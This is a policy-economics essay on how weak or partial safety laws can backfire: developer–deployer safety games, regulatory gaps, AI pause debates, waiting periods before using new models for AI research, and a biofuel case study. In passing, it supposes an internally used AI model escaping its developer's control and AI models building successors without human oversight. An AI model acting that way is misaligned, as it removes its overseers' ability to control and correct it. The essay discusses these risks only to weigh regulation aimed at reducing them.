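Solving such a game starts with the last move, which is D's. Another unit of safety brings D (1 − δ)r and costs it 2c₁(β₁ − β₀). D stops where the two are equal, so it adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁) to whatever G has provided. If that would leave the product below θD, D raises safety to θD, as long as it doesn't lose money by doing so.

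G can predict all this. With no rule, D adds the same amount whatever G does, so every unit G cuts lowers the final level by one unit and reduces G's revenue. G's best choice is then δr/2c₀. A minimum for D gives G another option, which is to do so little that D has to do extra work to reach θD. The final level is then θD however much G contributes, so any further work would cost G money without raising the level. G therefore contributes the least it can without breaking its own minimum or driving D out. D stays in only if β₀ is at least θD − √((1 − δ)rθD/c₁). G chooses whichever option earns it more.

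### A worked example

In this example, r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1, and the companies split the revenue equally, so δ is 0.5. With no rule, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.25², or 0.0625, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires 0.49 of D, slightly less than the product's current safety of 0.5, and nothing of G. If G does no safety work, D must supply the whole 0.49. That costs D 0.2401 against revenue of 0.245, so D earns about 0.005, which is barely better than quitting. G also receives 0.245 and spends nothing. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned by investing without the rule, so G stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

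Other minimums can do more damage. If G does nothing, it earns half of θD, which is more than 0.1875 whenever θD is above 0.375. D can bear the full cost as long as θD² is no more than half of θD, which is true up to θD = 0.5. So every minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 reduces the product's safety by a quarter.

| Minimum for G | Minimum for D | G adds | D adds | Final safety | G earns | D earns |
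|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Weakening a rule for D therefore has an uneven effect on safety. If negotiators cut D's minimum from 1 to 0.6, safety falls but stays above 0.5, the level with no law. If they cut it to 0.4, safety falls below that level. If they cut it further to 0.3, the rule has no effect and safety returns to 0.5.

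Laufer and colleagues also found that the range of harmful minimums is wider, and the damage greater, when G takes a larger share of the revenue. If G received only 20% in this example, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire, because G would do little of the safety work even without a rule.

### Why a stronger rule helps both companies

The last row of the table shows the remedy. If the regulator requires 0.5 of G and a final level of 1 from D, each company adds 0.5. Each receives 0.5 in revenue, spends 0.25 and earns 0.25. The product is twice as safe as with no rule, and both companies earn a third more.

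Companies can need a law to make them do profitable safety work because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the extra revenue. Each therefore stops too early. They could promise each other to add 0.5 apiece. But once G had done its part, D would earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, instead of 0.25 by keeping its promise. G would be left with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. G can foresee this, so it never makes the larger investment.

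The law solves the problem by making the promises binding. Economists call this a commitment device. The law has to bind both companies, because a minimum of 1 for D alone would let G cut its own contribution to 0.29 and leave D with no profit. The product would be just as safe, but D would have a strong reason to lobby for a lower minimum. If D's minimum were lowered to between 0.375 and 0.5, the law would backfire.

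Regulating G alone cannot backfire in this model, because D adds the same amount of safety however much G provides. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on developers, so this mechanism gives no reason to think that the weakened versions made AI less safe than no law would have, whatever their other flaws.

Even a modest minimum for G can prevent the harm. Suppose the law required 0.25 of G, which G already does, and 0.49 of D. G could no longer cut back, D would add its usual 0.25, and safety would stay at 0.5. This supports Anthropic's argument for SB 53 that a law can be useful by stopping leading developers from doing less. But the minimum has to be close to what G already does, because with a minimum of 0.2, G would drop to 0.2 and safety would again fall to 0.49.

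### How general the result is

The backfire doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Laufer and colleagues proved that in every one-attribute game of this form, where costs rise with the square of the contribution and each company receives some of the revenue, there is a minimum for D below the unregulated safety level that makes the product less safe. They also proved that the regulator can always make both companies better off by setting G's minimum slightly above what G would have contributed and raising the final level by twice as much.

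In a fuller version of the model, the companies also invest in performance. A company that adds α of performance and β of safety pays aα² + 2xαβ + bβ², where a and b are the costs of the two kinds of work and x is how much they interfere with each other. If x is negative, doing both together costs less than doing them separately. Each unit of performance brings in revenue p, and each unit of safety brings in s. Laufer and colleagues proved that some safety minimum for D backfires whenever x is smaller than all three of √(ab), a·s/p and b·p/s for both companies.

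Under these conditions, both companies would invest in safety as well as performance without a rule. If the market rewarded only performance, they would invest nothing in safety without a rule, so a rule could not reduce that investment. The danger is therefore greatest where companies already do some safety work for commercial reasons. The proof that a well-placed pair of minimums benefits both companies also requires that x not be too far below zero. If safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, the market may already lead the companies to do enough for their own purposes.

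The two-attribute game was also solved by computer for 105,651 pairs of minimums, with a, b, p and s all set to 1, x set to 0 and revenue split equally. Some pairs backfired, and others made both companies better off. A low minimum for G did not always prevent a backfire.

A minimum can still backfire if the companies renegotiate their split of the revenue once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues tested this in a further 49,686 simulated games, in which the companies chose the split that maximized their total earnings, their earnings multiplied together, or the earnings of whichever company did worse. Some minimums backfired under each method. In the one-attribute example with a minimum of 0.49, companies that maximize their total earnings would give G about 88% of the revenue. Each would then add 0.245, and the product would still be less safe than with no rule. These simulations show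 that the result holds under more conditions, but they use the same equations and are not evidence about real companies.

### Would deployers make up for a developer's cuts anyway?

In a rival economic model, a weak safety rule does not backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that sells access to its AI model to several firms that compete for customers. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms do further safety training themselves. Because they bear the cost of accidents, they will pay more for a safer model. In this setting, a weak minimum safety standard for the firms changes nothing, and a strict one never reduces the developer's safety work. A very strict standard could still make the technology unprofitable and drive companies away from it.

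Tsoy attributes the different result partly to competition and bargaining, which Laufer and colleagues did not model in the same way. Judging by the equations, the costs of safety work seem to matter more. In Tsoy's model, each further unit of safety training costs a firm the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the firm aims for a target level of safety in the finished product. If the developer does less safety work, the firm makes up the difference, with or without a law. A legal minimum below the target therefore gives the developer no new information.

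In the model of Laufer and colleagues, D has no such target. It adds 0.25 whether G has contributed a lot or nothing, and only the law makes it fill the gap. The disagreement is therefore about whether companies that use a model strengthen their own safeguards when its developer weakens its safeguards, which researchers could observe. A weak rule for these companies is harmless if they would fully make up the difference without a law, but it may backfire if they would not.

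Deployers probably vary in how much safety work they do. A bank may insist on a certain error rate and do whatever is needed to reach it, while a small company that builds a chatbot may add a standard filter and do nothing more. Deployers may also be unable to tell how much work the developer has left undone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users of a model may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier in the supply chain.

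When there is more than one deployer, a weak rule can also make products it doesn't cover less safe. Suppose that G sells to two specialists, with the same costs and revenue split as before, and pays for its own safety work only once. With no rule, G adds 0.5, each specialist adds 0.25, and both products reach 0.75. Now suppose the law requires one specialist's product to reach 0.7 and sets no requirement for the other. G does best to cut its contribution to 0.25. The regulated product falls to 0.7, and the unregulated one falls to 0.5 because its specialist doesn't have to make up the difference. By this logic, a weak rule for medical AI could make the same developer's model less safe for everyone else. This example leaves out competition between developers, which might make cutting back less profitable.

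### Other assumptions

In the model, safety is a single number that either company can raise, but some safety work isn't interchangeable in this way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the developer can most reliably stop an AI model from producing prohibited content or repeating sensitive training data, while other risks appear only once a company has connected the model to particular tools. If G neglects a problem that only G can fix, D can't fix it however much it spends. If the law measured that problem, D would have to leave the market, so G would have a reason not to neglect it. Otherwise, D could comply with a product that was more dangerous than its score suggested.

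The assumption that D can only add safety is also doubtful. Laufer and colleagues cite research showing that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even unintentionally. Where that is common, even a weak minimum for D could help by preventing D from undoing G's work.

Regulators also can't measure safety precisely. They judge a system from a limited number of tests, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that a badly chosen measure can lend "false legitimacy to weak compliance standards". In the worked example, the harmful minimums lie between 0.375 and 0.5. A regulator who couldn't measure the market's current safety would have trouble knowing whether a proposed minimum was in that range.

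Enforcement is also imperfect. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that must be open enough to inspection to satisfy its customers' purchasing rules. Regulators can punish the vendor only if someone finds evidence. The vendor meets the visible requirement exactly and does too little to reduce harm. In the paper's numerical example, the risk of harm is 60% with no safety work. If customers find it hard to switch vendors and nobody has independent audit rights, the vendor reduces the risk only to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers the risk to 27%, and adding strong audit rights lowers it to zero.

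G stops investing because it expects D to reach the minimum and revenue to hold up. If poor enforcement lets D fake its compliance, the effect could depend on whether customers notice. If they do, revenue falls, and G has a reason to keep investing. If they trust the paperwork, G and D can both cut back, and the product may end up well below 0.49. Negotiators who remove an audit requirement make the second outcome more likely.

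Laufer and colleagues also leave out legal liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard argument from the economics of accidents: if several parties can each reduce a risk, any that faces no liability will tend to invest too little. G is in that position when a rule covers only D. But making G liable does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that G in the worked example also pays damages, which fall by 0.1 for each unit of safety in the finished product. Without regulation, safety rises to 0.55. A minimum of 0.49 for D still leads G to stop investing, because D's work now reduces G's damages too, and safety falls by more than it did without liability.

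Liability for flaws in G's own work is more effective, because D can't reduce it on G's behalf. In the example, a minimum of 0.49 stops backfiring only if G's damages fall by more than 0.46 per unit of final safety. If the damages depend on G's own contribution instead, 0.23 is enough. European law has moved some way toward this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective components and software strictly liable, so a victim need not prove carelessness. Tsoy cautions that if lawmakers merely move existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer can pass the cost back through higher fees, and nobody's safety work changes.

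### What evidence would confirm the effect

Laufer and colleagues offer no data from real companies. A good test would need a law that binds deployers but not developers and sets a minimum safety level close to what products already achieve. Researchers could then run the same safety tests on general-purpose models and on the products built from them, before and after the law took effect. They could compare developers that sell mainly to regulated industries with developers that do not.

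If the model is right, a weak safety law should lead the more exposed developers to make their general-purpose models less safe and the deployers who buy them to spend more on safety. The finished products should end up only as safe as the law requires, which is less safe than before. Products clustering at the legal minimum would not confirm the model, because ordinary compliance looks the same. The key evidence would be a fall in developers' own safety effort, which is hard to observe because developers rarely publish what they spend on safety. Profits could give another clue, since developers should earn more after such a law and deployers less.

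Researchers could test the central disagreement with Tsoy before such a law exists. Developers update their models often, and some updates weaken a safeguard. Researchers could track whether deployers respond by adding their own protections, which would help show whether deployers aim for a fixed level of safety or do a fixed amount of safety work.

### The European dispute over foundation models

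The model also predicts that developers will lobby for laws that regulate only the companies using their AI models. European governments came close to adopting that approach in late 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, or general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. France opposed any regulation of these models and won support from Germany and Italy. European developers, including France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had pressed for lighter rules.

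In November, the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. According to Euractiv (2023), they wanted no penalties until developers had systematically broken the codes and officials had analyzed the failures. Developers would also have to publish model cards, which briefly describe a model. The governments argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as quoted by TechInformed. A parliament official told Euractiv that the proposal was "a declaration of war".

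The governments had a reasonable case. The same model can correct grammar or screen patients, and its developer can't foresee every use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that the developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from any eventual harm than the maker of a single-purpose system. A company that uses AI to screen patients knows far more than the developer about what could go wrong in screening.

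But the proposal would have left binding minimums for companies in D's position and none, at least initially, for those in G's. A weak rule can backfire under this arrangement, but only if the minimum for D is below the level of safety the market already provides. It is unclear whether that would have been the case, because the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, may well have demanded more than companies were doing. If they did, the model implies that products would have been safer but the work would have been divided unfairly, with deployers paying for much of what developers left undone.

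The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties for developers. The final Act divides responsibility among providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems built on them and companies that deploy those systems. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the legal duties of its provider. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and share information with companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic (large-scale) risks and report serious incidents.

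The final Act is therefore closer to the model's remedy than the joint paper was, but does not fully match it. A duty to share information helps a deployer see what a developer has left undone, but does not require the developer to do it. The stricter duties cover only the most powerful models and only large-scale risks. A developer could meet all these duties and still leave a company that uses its model in hiring to deal with the model's everyday errors and biases. When the Commission proposed in 2025 to delay the high-risk rules, it left the developers' duties on schedule. During such a delay, the binding minimums fall mainly on developers. The public loses some protection, but developers cannot rely on a stricter rule for deployers as a reason to cut back on safety.

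## What happens when a law covers only part of the risky activity?

A safety rule that applies only to deployers leaves developers free to do less about safety. Other laws don't cover small companies, existing products, private use or foreign countries, and some of the risky activity may then shift to whatever is left out. This is called displacement. For example, a factory can relocate to a country with looser rules, or buyers can switch from a regulated product to an unregulated one. Displacement can also happen over time, when companies rush to finish a project before a law takes effect, or keep old equipment running because the law applies only to new equipment.

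Negotiators often create these gaps by granting exemptions in return for support. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explained why US laws so often exempt existing equipment. Existing companies can lobby, but nobody lobbies for a factory that doesn't exist yet. In the 1960s, for example, California car owners defeated a requirement to fit pollution controls to cars they already had. Strict rules for newcomers also protect established companies from competition, so those companies may support a law that exempts them. Environmental groups often accept these exemptions because a strict standard for new plants is at least a symbol of progress.

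An exemption lets some harm continue and also gives the exempt companies an advantage over their regulated competitors, so the exempt activity tends to grow or last longer.

### Electricity from other states

In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, Fowlie (2009) modeled an industry in which a few large producers compete and only some have to pay for their emissions. Fowlie used the model to simulate a carbon market for California's electricity that exempted power plants in other states. When the rule raises costs for plants in California, out-of-state plants sell more power there. In the simulation, the partial rule reduced emissions about a third as much as a rule covering every supplier, and each ton of reduction cost more than twice as much.

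The partial rule lost two-thirds of the possible benefit but still did better than no rule. As in the earlier example of two activities, a partial rule can do net harm if the exempt producers pollute more than the regulated ones. If the exempt producers are cleaner, it can cut emissions more than a complete rule would. The most worrying exemption is one for the dirtiest producers, who also have the most to gain by lobbying for it.

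### Old power plants and old cars

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict federal limits for new industrial plants but exempted existing ones from limits on some of the most harmful pollutants. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016), based on a book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, blames this exemption for serious, lasting harm to public health, mostly from old coal-fired power plants.

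The owner of an old plant replaces it when rising maintenance costs make a new one the better investment. A rule that makes new plants more expensive delays the replacement. Suppose an old plant emits 10 units of pollution a year, an unregulated new plant would emit 6, and a regulated new plant emits 2. Without a rule, the owner replaces the plant after five years, and emissions over 20 years total 140 units. If the rule leads the owner to wait ten years, the total falls to 120, although emissions during the first ten years rise from 80 to 100. If the owner waits 15 years, the rule backfires by raising the total to 160.

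When old plants are exempt, a stricter standard for new plants can increase pollution by making the old ones more valuable. Legislators who can't remove the exemption may do better to relax the standard for new plants. Stavins warned that the problem lasts longest where equipment wears out slowly, as it does in power plants.

Stavins's survey of the evidence found that such exemptions do delay replacement, raise the cost of cutting pollution, and sometimes slow environmental progress. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) studied a federal program that requires costly sulfur dioxide controls on new boilers but not on existing ones. Using new data on each state's own sulfur rules, it found that the exemption made old boilers less likely to be retired.

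Because old boilers were retired later, the law did less good than one covering every boiler would have. To show net harm, researchers would have to find that the extra pollution from old boilers exceeded the reduction from cleaner new ones. The comparison with a stronger law is also hypothetical, since Congress might not have passed one.

Fuel-economy standards raise the price of new cars, which makes used cars more valuable, so owners repair cars that they would otherwise have scrapped. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured this effect using U.S. data on used-car registrations and prices. They used changes in the price of gasoline, which affect the value of efficient and inefficient cars differently. When a used car's value rose by 10%, its chance of being scrapped fell by about 7%. In a model of fuel-economy standards, delayed scrapping offset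 13–16% of the expected fuel savings.

At least 84% of the savings therefore survived, so the standards lost some benefit but were far from backfiring. The loss may be even smaller, because Bento, Roth and Zuo estimated in *Vehicle Lifetime and Scrappage Behavior* that a 10% increase in price reduces scrapping by only about 4%. Jacobsen and van Benthem later warned in a comment on a proposed federal rule that they had not estimated how fuel-economy standards affect the total number of cars on the road.

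### Gaps in AI laws

A developer can stay below a computing threshold by training a slightly smaller model or by distilling a large model into a small one. It can also use more computing power on running a model, rather than on training, so that the model works through a problem for longer. A cluster of models just under 10²⁶ operations would suggest that developers were avoiding California's threshold, but they disclose too little for outsiders to detect such a cluster reliably.

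Developers have little reason to avoid SB 53, though. Few companies would give up a more capable model to escape disclosure duties and a maximum fine of $1 million. Staying under the act's $500 million revenue threshold would cost even more, since a company would have to turn away customers. Training the models in a subsidiary wouldn't help, because the act counts affiliates' revenue.

Weakening a law's duties therefore reduces displacement, because companies have less reason to avoid the law, but narrowing its scope while keeping the duties strict increases displacement, because companies still have reason to avoid the law and can do so more easily. SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost both scope and duties, so they probably cause little displacement. A ban on releasing dangerous models that applied only to the richest developers would cause more.

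Avoidance might not increase the danger, because a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below the law's threshold will often end up with a less dangerous one. The greater risk is that customers and researchers move to an exempt company that is just as capable but less careful.

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model leave a different gap. A company can postpone the release and keep using the model internally, for instance to speed up its own AI research. Someone could still steal the model, or it could escape the company's control, and the public would know less about it. California and New York partly close this gap by requiring summaries of internal risks.

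annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a stricter rule. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The waiting period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The developer could continue training the model in the meantime. annawang chose not to block further training, partly because this would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

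National borders make these gaps harder to close. A law that covers every model sold in a country applies to foreign developers, but not to the models they use only in their own laboratories. The country could also regulate every laboratory within its borders, which would cover internal use there, but it still could not control what a foreign company did at home with a model it never exported.

### The argument that a partial pause backfires

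Some people want governments to stop companies from training more powerful AI models until researchers know how to make them safe. An ideal pause would cover every country that could build such models. Negotiators might limit it to one country, a few months or only some of the work.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that advocates should judge the pause governments would probably adopt, not the advocates' preferred version. Belrose expected a realistic pause to leave out some countries and to let companies keep developing better computer chips, which have many uses besides AI.

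Belrose assumed that the computing power available for a given price would keep doubling every two and a half years, making it 16 times greater after ten years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train much more powerful models. This store of unused computing power is called a hardware overhang. Researchers usually find and correct faults in one model before the next, slightly stronger one arrives. After a sudden jump in capability, they would have less time for this.

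The size of the overhang depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. At Belrose's rate, the computing power that a dollar buys would grow by 15% in six months and 32% in a year. Companies might also add to the total by continuing to buy chips during the pause, but a short pause could not produce a jump nearly as large as a ten-year one.

Belrose's other main argument was that a pause in one country would hand the lead to less careful developers. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for companies abroad, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent foreign computers to avoid detection. Governments outside the pause would invest more in AI while they had a chance to get ahead. As those governments caught up, the pausing countries would face pressure to restart quickly, making a gradual return less likely.

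### Replies to the argument

An overhang lets developers catch up with where they would have been without a pause, but does not by itself put them ahead. Dangerous AI would therefore arrive no earlier, and perhaps later. The pause would backfire only if the harm from faster progress afterward outweighed whatever researchers and governments achieved with the extra time. A long pause might also reduce demand for AI chips, and with it the investment that improves them.

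Belrose also assumed that AI would progress gradually unless a pause disrupted it, an assumption that looks weaker now. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI itself perhaps responsible for 80% of the acceleration. They all expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. If they are right, the gradual progress Belrose wanted to protect may not happen even without a pause.

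Belrose's worry that a pause would force safety researchers to work with weak models also applies less now, because they would have models far more capable than GPT-4 to study.

The risk of losing the lead is harder to dismiss. One reply is that a national pause could be a stopgap while governments negotiate international rules. Belrose answered that advocates cannot assume those rules will follow, and must ask whether a pause without them would be worse than no pause.

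The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has a plan for that outcome. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. This would limit the damage from a failed pause if the government recognized the failure in time and was willing to restart.

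Others would make international coverage part of the policy from the beginning. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous AI research, and check that members complied. Belrose opposed a global pause as well, but for a different reason: a body powerful enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny. Making the pause weaker or stronger would not answer that objection.

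### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much milder slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted the law to set speed limits, mainly to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, generation after generation, without human involvement or understanding.

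Under the proposal, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If regulators judged "significantly" by comparing each model only with the one before it, a company could make a series of small improvements and never have to wait. annawang's version avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its waiting period.

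Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and security against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

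Lifland estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but noted that the true figure was probably slightly higher. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
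|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
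| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Anthropic makes up more than 90% of the six-week delay because its other research continues. When pretraining begins in January, the company can use what its researchers have learned in the meantime. annawang calls this an algorithmic overhang. It resembles Belrose's hardware overhang, except that better methods accumulate instead of better chips.

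A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the research itself, and does so with each new model. But as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock concluded that the proposed wait would not provide that much time. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

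The estimate of two to three days shows that the delay has a small effect, not that it backfires. If Anthropic reaches dangerous capabilities only a few days later, its competitors gain only a few days on it. They might gain more commercially, because customers may not wait for a late model. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose. Better security could prevent a theft, and better alignment could make the model safer, even if neither changed when dangerous capabilities arrived.

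One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay achieved little but did no harm compared with Anthropic's ordinary schedule.

A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days could do more good, but it carries a greater risk of backfiring if it applies only in the United States. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not slow down, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up most of a six-month lead. Whether that made the world less safe would depend on how careful the Chinese companies were and how the American ones used the time.

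Amodei responds to this concern by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions (as reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Chinese companies might also slow down on their own, to the extent that they train their models on the outputs of American ones.

Shortening the wait to 14 days would reduce both its benefit and how much of their lead American companies could lose. Limiting it to one country would reduce the benefit without reducing the risk to that lead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. One of them warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse" and that a slowdown would work only if countries did it together.

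## What happens when a safety policy is adopted for other reasons?

Legislators can pass a bill without agreeing on what it is for. One may support limits on chip exports to prevent an AI catastrophe, another to hold back a foreign rival. The text can satisfy both when it passes, but officials then have to set quotas, grant exceptions and spend budgets, and they tend to do this according to their own aims. As a result, the policy can lose much of its value for safety even if nobody weakens its text.

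### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) gives the classic account of such alliances. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because closed stores meant less competition. Only the Baptists wanted people to drink less, and if every customer had turned to a bootlegger, the laws would not have achieved that.

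Yandle later added, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), that bootleggers usually care about a regulation's details, while Baptists may care most about the principle. A Sunday ban on drinking, rather than selling, would not have appealed to bootleggers. His main modern example was a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act that made every new coal-fired power plant install scrubbers, costly devices that remove sulfur, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did Eastern producers of high-sulfur coal, since a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

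### The Renewable Fuel Standard

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires fuel suppliers to blend a minimum amount of biofuel into gasoline and diesel. Congress created it in 2005 and greatly expanded it in 2007. *Selected Issues Related to an Expansion of the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (Yacobucci and Schnepf, 2007) traced the interest in biofuels to high oil prices, worries about climate change and a desire to help rural economies. At a U.S. Senate hearing, one speaker called biofuels "good energy policy, good environmental policy, and good national security policy".

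In a 2010 Belfer Center paper, *How Good Politics Results in Bad Policy*, the economist Robert Lawrence argued that this vagueness won votes but led to bad policy. Farm groups, unions, evangelicals, carmakers and some environmental groups backed the biofuel mandate, mostly for different reasons. Some environmentalists saw it as a realistic substitute for stricter fuel-economy standards, which carmakers had fought for years. Lawrence objected that a government needs at least one policy for each goal, and that the mandate was not the most efficient way to reach any of the goals its supporters named.

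The farm and climate goals also conflict. Most of the biofuel has been corn ethanol. Farmers gain when the mandate raises the price of corn, but the higher price encourages them to plow up grassland, which releases carbon from the soil.

Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, estimated the size of this effect from 2008 to 2016 by comparing what happened with what their models suggested would have happened under the smaller 2005 mandate. By their estimate, the expansion added 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year and raised the price of corn by 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 70%. They used land-use records to estimate how farmers respond to prices, and satellite data to identify which land farmers had probably converted. Farmers ended up with an estimated 2.1 million more hectares of cropland than they would otherwise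 have had, mostly by converting new land and partly by keeping land they would have retired.

Lark and colleagues spread the resulting carbon emissions over 30 years, added nitrous oxide from the extra fertilizer, and got a total of 38.7 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of ethanol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had expected land-use change within the United States to reduce emissions by 3.8 grams. Putting the new figure into EPA's calculation raises corn ethanol's emissions from 73.2 grams to 115.7, compared with 93.1 for gasoline. Ethanol's emissions are then 24% higher than gasoline's, although the law requires them to be at least 20% lower.

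### Objections to the estimate

Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”*, argued that the estimate was much too high. Two of them worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which produces a rival model of ethanol's emissions called GREET. The group thought Lark and colleagues had probably counted 9 grams of fertilizer emissions twice, because the older models already included them. They also checked aerial images of places in two counties and found that much of the supposedly new cropland had been farmland lying idle for less than ten years. Such soil has less carbon to lose than old grassland, so they suggested the estimate of soil carbon losses was two to eight times too high.

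USDA's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Lark and colleagues' figures imply an average loss of about 73 tons of carbon dioxide per acre. Much of the land had been in a federal conservation program, typically for 10 to 15 years. To store that much in 15 years, the land would have needed to absorb nearly 5 tons per acre a year, about twelve times the rate the department uses. The department acknowledged that some land had been out of farming for longer, but even over 30 years the rate would be about six times its own.

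The table applies these objections to three models of ethanol's emissions. The last two columns are simple recalculations from the published figures.

| Ethanol compared with gasoline | Original model | With Lark and colleagues' figure | Without the 9 grams for fertilizer | Also with half the land emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 21% lower | 24% higher | 15% higher | 1% lower |
| California's fuel regulator | 24% lower | 12.5% higher | 3% higher | 13% lower |
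| GREET | 42% lower | 3% lower | 13% lower | 29% lower |

If both objections are right, ethanol has lower greenhouse gas emissions than gasoline in all three models, but it meets the 20% requirement only in GREET. EPA's original projection met the requirement narrowly, and only because it counted a small saving from domestic land use. Without that saving, ethanol's advantage falls to 17%.

Lark, in *Lark Response to Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US RFS” Study*, called the critics' conclusions unsupported and maintained that the converted land was specifically pasture and conservation land. Replying to other critics, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Falconi et al*, noted that their own price and land-area estimates were within the range of earlier studies. The main disagreement is about how much carbon each hectare loses. Plevin, Jones and colleagues (2022),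 in *Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates*, found that how a model classifies land was among the strongest influences on its result.

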